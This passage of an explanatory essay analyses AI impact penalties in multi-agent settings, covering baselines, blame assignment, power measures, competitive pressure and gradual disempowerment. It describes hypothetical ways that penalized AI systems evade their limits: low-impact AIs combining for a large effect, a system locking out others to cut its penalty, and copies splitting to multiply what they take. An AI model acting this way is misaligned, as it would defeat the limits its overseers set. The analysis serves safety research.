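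The distinction is also hard to draw. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (Woollard, 2024) examines several attempts, including Warren Quinn's account based on action and inaction, counterfactual tests from Shelly Kagan and Jonathan Bennett, and Jeff McMahan's account of removing a barrier to harm. Removing a barrier is hard to classify because the person acts, but something else causes the damage. Suppose the agent puts up a removable fence and takes it down on its next move. With the stepwise baseline and a rollout to step 10, the agent is penalized for the eight units it has exposed, as though it had done the harm. With the initial-inaction baseline, its penalty falls because it has only restored the default.

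The moving car raises the related problem of a person who has started something harmful and can still prevent the harm. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, describe Hanna's argument about "allowing oneself to have done harm". Explanations of how this differs from merely allowing harm seem to make it equivalent to doing harm, and explanations of how it differs from doing harm seem to make it equivalent to merely allowing it. The baselines differ in the same way over the agent that has accelerated towards the crossing. If it fails to brake, it receives the full penalty for the pedestrian's death under the initial inaction baseline, whereas the stepwise baseline adds nothing to the penalty it received when it accelerated.

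## What a penalty on one system does in a population of many

Most of the calculations so far involve one penalized agent and one rival. Designers who adopt impact penalties would probably apply them to many systems at once, while other developers kept building systems without them. Both conditions change what a limit on each system can achieve.

### Small impacts that add up

Armstrong and Levinstein list as a known problem with their approach that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact through their separate decisions, even though no single AI does. Their asteroid example produces a large combined impact deliberately, by having two AIs, Alice and Bob, each supply one coordinate for a laser. Each stays within its impact limit because it is nearly indifferent to how the world turns out if the other is on.

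Armstrong and Levinstein suggest indifference as the remedy for accidental sums too. Designers would make each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, so it would have no reason to leave half of a dangerous scheme for another AI to finish. But indifference doesn't obviously keep effects from piling up. If a hundred AIs share a pool of 100 units and each plans as though it were alone, each may take the one unit its penalty allows, which would empty the pool. Armstrong and Levinstein call the remedy a patch, and they warn that designers who keep patching an idea stop when they can no longer think of objections, which may be before the idea is safe.

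The remedy also has to work for systems that can see one another. Armstrong and Levinstein consider letting an AI form general concepts of low impact, such as "don't take over the world", for worlds where the other AI is off, and then apply them in worlds where it is on. But many concepts that match in the first kind of world differ in the second. One of their examples is a rule under which nothing happens if the other AI is off and a nuclear war starts if it is on. This rule counts as low impact as long as the other AI stays off. People can tell that it is contrived, but Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to separate contrived concepts from natural ones.

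### Switching off one system or all of them

Suppose 100 systems share the pool of 100 units, with no rival. Each can take one unit for a reward of 1, and the penalty weight is 0.1. In an individual baseline, one system is switched off and the others act as they actually do, while in a joint baseline all 100 are switched off. The table gives one system's unweighted penalty when the other 99 take their units.

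| Baseline and measure | If it takes a unit | If it waits | Added by taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, difference in free units | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Joint, difference in free units | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Individual, difference squared | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Joint, difference squared | 10,000 | 9,801 | 199 |

With the simple difference, the joint baseline includes the whole loss but doesn't change anyone's behaviour. The other systems' 99 units count against this system whatever it does, so taking one more still adds only 0.1 to its penalty, and all 100 systems take their units. Squaring the difference without the joint baseline doesn't change behaviour either, because each system's own effect is only one unit. Using both changes together does limit how much is taken. The fifth unit to leave the pool then adds 9 to the squared deviation, which adds 0.9 to the penalty of the system that takes it. The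 sixth would add 11 to the squared deviation and 1.1 to the penalty, so only five systems take a unit and 95 units remain.

But each system is now penalized for what the other 99 do, so it gains by stopping them. Even with the simple difference, a system could cut its deviation from 100 to 1, and its penalty by 9.9, by locking out all the others before they moved and then taking its own unit. This is the clinginess of the starting-state baseline, because when only penalized systems change the pool, a world with all of them switched off is the same as the world at the start. Under the individual baseline, the lockout would leave 99 units free, compared with 1 in the baseline, a deviation of 98.

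If some rivals have no penalty, the designer has to decide whether to switch them off in the baseline too. Leaving them on may again hide the systems' combined effect. If the rivals would have emptied the pool anyway, the joint deviation eventually falls to zero, and 100 systems can take everything, just as a single replaceable agent could.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) gives a formal way to compare blame for one agent with blame for a group. For a group $S$, the paper defines

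$$\Delta_S = J(\pi_S^{*}, \pi^b_{-S}) - J(\pi^b)$$

where $J$ measures how well the whole system performs, $\pi^b$ is what the agents actually do, and $\pi_S^{*}$ is the best that the members of $S$ could have done while everyone else carried on as before. Suppose deflecting the asteroid is worth 1, and Alice and Bob both supply wrong coordinates. If Alice alone had corrected hers, the laser would still have missed, so $\Delta$ is 0 for Alice. It is also 0 for Bob, but 1 for the pair.

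This quantity compares outcomes with the best available policy rather than with inaction. If Alice and Bob had both stayed idle, the pair would have the same score of 1. A penalty based on it would therefore push systems to act where an inaction baseline lets them wait, and applying it would require knowing the best joint policy.

### What counts as one system

An individual baseline requires the designer to define what counts as one system. With the squared measure and a large pool, a single system takes five units, because a sixth would add more penalty than reward. If its developer runs 20,000 copies, they take 100,000 units in total when each has its own baseline, but only five when the designer treats them as one system. The simple difference removes this advantage of splitting, since each unit adds a penalty of 0.1 however many copies there are, but it also leaves the total without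 a limit.

Copies that share their work raise a further problem. Suppose a dispatcher gives each job to the first free copy. If copy 7 is off, copy 8 does its job, and the world ends up the same. Under an individual baseline, each of the 20,000 copies then has a deviation of about zero, whatever the fleet does. An agent at the original pool could escape a penalty because a rival would have taken the same units, whereas here the replacements are other copies that the developer built.

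Switching off the whole fleet in the baseline solves this, and in effect treats the developer as the system. That is natural when one company runs every copy for its own purposes. The system's boundary is less clear when competing firms rent copies of the same model, because the designer could group the copies by model, by customer or by task, and each grouping gives a different penalty.

### Splitting a joint penalty

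As late as 2020, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* observed that existing work had studied the side effects of a single agent, and listed the case of several agents as an open question. It also raised the possibility that one agent could reverse another's side effects.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, study robots that do no harm separately but do harm together. In their warehouse example, one robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor is no trouble, but several at once block the corridor for human workers. Their method has four steps:

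1. Each robot works out the best way to do its own task.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty for what the robots would do together.
3. The monitor divides this penalty among the robots according to blame.
4. Each robot plans again, still putting its task first but now trying to reduce its share of the penalty.

To assign blame, the monitor asks how far each robot could have lowered the joint penalty by itself. It changes only features that matter to the side effect and that the robot controls, such as the size of its shelf, and leaves the other robots as they are. Robot $i$'s share $B_i$ is

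$$B_i(s) = \frac{b_i(s)}{\sum_j b_j(s)}\, R_N(s), \qquad b_i(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(R_N^* + \epsilon + R_N(s) - \min_{s'} R_N(s')\Big)$$

Here $R_N(s)$ is the joint penalty in state $s$, $R_N^*$ is the largest possible joint penalty, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $s'$ ranges over the alternatives open to the robot.

Suppose the joint penalty is 6 and the largest possible is 10. One robot could have lowered the penalty to 2 by carrying a smaller shelf, and the other could have done nothing to lower it. Ignoring $\epsilon$, their values of $b$ are 7 and 5, so the first robot's share is 3.5 and the second's is 2.5. The shares add up to the joint penalty, as Shapley shares add up to a loss, and the robot with a better alternative gets the larger share. But the other robot still gets over 40% of the total, because the term $R_N^*$ gives every robot a sizeable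 share before any comparison with its alternatives.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method in simulations of a warehouse, a kitchen and an underwater sampling task, and with two small wheeled robots making deliveries indoors. The robots had to pass through some harmful states to do their work. The table shows how often they entered such states.

| Method | Harmful states encountered |
|---|---|
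| No attempt to avoid side effects | 40.33% |
| Difference reward (a standard way to credit each agent) | 38.86% |
| *Be Considerate*, adapted for several agents | 46.83% |
| Blame assignment, generalized to new states | 10.33% |

The adapted version of *Be Considerate* did worse than making no attempt to avoid side effects. Rustagi and Saisubramanian explain that with so few robots the joint penalty was small, so each robot did less to avoid them. In simulations with 100 agents, the basic version of blame assignment took about 4 minutes for the sampling task and 205 minutes for the kitchen.

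These results depend on conditions that competitors for a resource would not meet. The monitor must already know which joint outcomes are harmful. The method also assumes that each robot's movements and task reward depend only on its own actions, whereas at the pool, anything one party takes is unavailable to the other. The robots are also cooperative. In many of the simulations, only the half of the robots with the most blame changed their plans, and the joint penalty still fell. The other half had nothing to gain from crowding into a corridor that the others had left clear, but a rival at the pool would gain from every unit the penalized agents left.

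*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) claims more broadly that, in networks of agents, local penalties that take few resources to apply are enough to keep collective harm within a bound without reducing total welfare. It argues that a harmful pattern cannot last once the penalties make it a losing strategy for the agents involved. The penalties must therefore outweigh what those agents gain, and they must apply to those agents, so the theorem gives no protection against a rival that bears no penalty.

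Tracing blame can help even without a penalty. *The Helpful Agent Problem* also tested automatic feedback when a favour later caused errors elsewhere. One version listed every file agents had edited in the last round, and another used a counterfactual test to identify the exact code responsible. The results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep granting favours but in safer ways.

### When only some systems are penalized

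Suppose constrained systems start with 90% of all resources and grow by 5% per period, while unconstrained systems start with 10% and grow by 15%. These rates are invented for illustration. The two groups have equal shares after $n$ periods, where

$$0.9 \times 1.05^n = 0.1 \times 1.15^n, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 9}{\ln(1.15/1.05)} \approx 24$$

After about 48 periods the starting shares have reversed, even though the constrained systems have grown. By period 24 they hold more than three times what they started with, and all of them may have kept to their limits throughout.

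| Assumption | Periods until the shares are equal |
|---|---|
| As above | 24 |
| Constrained systems start with 99% | 51 |
| Constrained systems grow by 14% instead of 5% | 252 |
| Unconstrained systems also lose 10% of their holdings each period | Never |

Applying the penalty more widely at the start only delays the result, by about 26 periods if the unconstrained share is cut to a tenth of its size. The growth rates matter more, and it is far from certain that a penalty slows growth as much as the example assumes.

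Some penalties would hardly slow growth. Under a loss-only version of attainable utility, an agent at the pool can gather units as fast as its rival. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's robots put their tasks first and avoid side effects only as far as the tasks allow, so the penalty reduces their performance little or not at all, though they can't avoid every side effect. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, a penalty lowered the success rate of the agents asking for favours by 7 percentage points, while the absent team's success rate hardly changed. But that penalty covered one known harm. An all-change penalty on attainable utility discourages the agent from gaining any ability, which is much closer to a direct limit on growth.

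The unconstrained systems might also grow more slowly than the example assumes. They would lose their whole advantage if accidents they cause and shutdowns by owners or regulators removed an average of about 9% of their holdings per period. But this would require the losses to fall on the systems that cause them, and if an unconstrained system empties a shared pool, the constrained systems lose access to it too.

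Constant growth rates also require that free resources never run out. If they run out once the total has quadrupled, that happens around period 20, when the constrained systems still hold 59%. The outcome after that depends on whether the unconstrained systems can take resources from the others, because the stepwise baseline with an all-change penalty discourages an agent from recovering what a rival has taken.

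*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a model of regulation to show another way that partial coverage can go wrong. One company creates a general-purpose AI model and chooses how safe to make it. A second company adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. The two share the revenue, which in the simplest case rises with the safety of the finished product.

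For example, suppose revenue is twice the final safety level, the companies split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5 and the product reaches a level of 1. If a regulator requires only the second company to reach 0.8, the first earns the most by adding nothing and the second adds only the required 0.8, so the rule lowers the product's safety from 1 to 0.8. But if the regulator requires 0.6 from the first company and 1.2 from the finished product, safety rises to 1.2 and each company's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.84.

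The first company puts in less effort because the rule guarantees that somebody else will do the work. An unconstrained developer might similarly take less care of a shared resource if it knew constrained systems would leave some untouched. The comparison is loose because the two companies in the model profit from the same product, while a rival at the pool profits at the agent's expense.

### Measuring power among several agents

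Turner's hope was that each AI would gain little power for itself. To apply this to a population, a designer has to define power when the result depends on what others do. Jacob Stavrianos, in a project that Turner mentored, defined a player's power as the reward it could expect if it responded as well as possible to everyone else's strategies, averaged over the goals it might have:

$$\text{Power}_i(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\Big]$$

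Here $t_i$ is the player's goal, $a_i$ its action, $\sigma_{-i}$ the other players' strategies, and $f_i$ the expected reward. Stavrianos proved that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the sum of the players' power is at least that total. The two are equal only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing its own strategy.

A one-round version of the pool shows why. The agent and the rival each choose to wait or grab. If they choose the same action, each gets five units. Otherwise, the one that grabs gets nine and the other gets one.

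| Agent | Rival | Agent's units | Rival's units | Agent's power | Rival's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Waits | Grabs | 1 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Grabs | Grabs | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When both wait, total power is 18, because each could have had nine units by grabbing. When both grab, neither can take advantage of the other, and total power is 10. Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as agents get better at pursuing their goals, and that one player's gain then tends to be another's loss.

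In the table, when the rival grabs, the agent's power is 5 whether the agent waits or grabs, because power depends on what the agent could do, not on what it does. The agent's grab lowers only the rival's power, from 9 to 5. A penalty on changes in the agent's own power would therefore not penalize the grab at all in this game. In a longer game, where units taken now are useful later, the penalty would probably register some of the effect.

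Few real conflicts are constant-sum, and the theory for the other kinds is unfinished. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* reports only a partial result for games in which all players want the same thing, where power doesn't seem to be scarce in the same way. It also conjectures a general link between how well players' goals agree and how scarce power is. *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT* proposes a companion measure of how much one player affects a chosen outcome, which its author describes as unreviewed.

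*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) proposes penalizing an agent for giving others power over it, rather than for gaining power itself. It defines player $j$'s power over player $i$ as the amount by which $j$ could reduce $i$'s reward by acting against $i$ for a single step. In one of the paper's games, an agent can play X for a reward of 3, which the other player could reduce to 0, or Y for a reward of 2, which the other player cannot reduce. With a weight of $\lambda$ on power, X is worth $3 - 3\lambda$, so the agent prefers Y once $\lambda$ is above 1/3.

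Li and Dennis found that the penalty has to apply in every state. If it applies only at the start, the remaining agents have no reason to guard against another failure after one teammate fails or turns hostile. They would go back to working as an assembly line, in which any one agent can stop production. Li and Dennis also proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in which each agent makes the best trade-off between reward and power. Ordinary game theory doesn't guarantee this, because the penalty depends on the players' strategies as well as on their actions.

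Their definition suits partners who might turn against the agent. If a partner at the pool normally waits but could fence the agent out before it took anything, the partner's power over the agent is 10 units. The rival in the running example has no such power, because it already takes a unit at every step and has no more harmful option. A penalty based on this definition would discourage the agent from relying on a partner but would not register a competitor that was already doing as much harm as it could.

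Li and Dennis's theorem covers agents with conflicting goals, but their experiments used only teams with a shared reward. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's experiments were also cooperative. Neither set of experiments included a penalized agent competing with an unpenalized one for the same resources, so neither tested the situation in the growth illustration above.

Whoever monitors such a contest may need a measure that none of the agents uses. Koen Holtman, in the comments on Vika's post, pointed to a toy world in which agents collect batteries and the researchers judge the result by how equally the batteries end up divided, a measure the agent's own model doesn't explicitly include. Holtman considered it an important challenge to generalize measures made for one toy world so that they work in any world, and he was puzzled that researchers seldom tried.

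### The pressure to drop the penalty

In the analysis so far, developers have kept their penalties. Suppose instead that each of two developers in the one-round game can drop a penalty that makes its agent wait. Dropping it raises the agent's take from five units to nine if the other developer keeps its penalty, and from one to five if the other drops it. The gain is four units either way, so each developer drops the penalty unless doing so leads to a loss of more than four units outside the game.

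In a 2019 forum discussion, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, critics argued that the first actor to discard the penalty decides the outcome, however many others keep it. The strength of this argument depends on how fast that actor grows. If a developer with 1% of all resources drops its penalty and then grows by 15% per period while everyone else grows by 5%, it needs about 51 periods to draw level with the rest combined, which leaves time for others to notice and respond. If its resources instead double every period, it needs about seven periods.

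Another participant thought that impact measures were a sensible habit but not a way to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. The participant compared them to politeness, such as walking on the pavement without startling birds. In this view, a solution to alignment would probably include an impact measure, but developing one separately brings that solution no nearer. The participant also noted that a penalty on side effects discourages good ones as well as bad. Each benefit the penalty rules out gives a developer under competitive pressure another reason to remove it.

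The critics also argued that a penalty does little against gradual drift. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop a version of this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people could lose influence over economies, cultures and governments without any AI seizing power, as AI systems gradually replace human work and judgment. These institutions have served people partly because they depended on people to run them, and that dependence would weaken.

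An impact penalty is poorly suited to such a process. Suppose 100 systems take over one task each, and each step removes 1% of the influence people still have. People end up with about 37% of their original influence, but no single system removes more than 1% of the original amount. Many of the steps would incur no penalty, either because a competitor's system would have taken the job anyway or because the decisive act was a manager's choice to install the system. An idle-machine baseline would also leave out the replaced workers, as it left out the pool's dismissed watchman.

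In his reply to the pessimists, Turner agreed that there was no good account yet of how impact measures would scale to very capable systems, or of how to get every developer to use them. He also thought there was a decent chance that no simple, airtight formula exists. He was still optimistic, partly because the aim is simple: an agent should achieve its goal without becoming more able to achieve it. Design changes had also fixed earlier faults in attainable utility, and because power is useful for so many goals, there are many ways to measure it, one of which may work. He also valued the research for what it reveals about how agents affect one another, whether or not anyone deploys a penalty.

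These are reasons to expect progress on the design of a single agent, and past repairs to attainable utility give them some support. They don't answer the critics' point about competition, which would apply even to a perfect penalty, because a developer could still gain four units by removing it.
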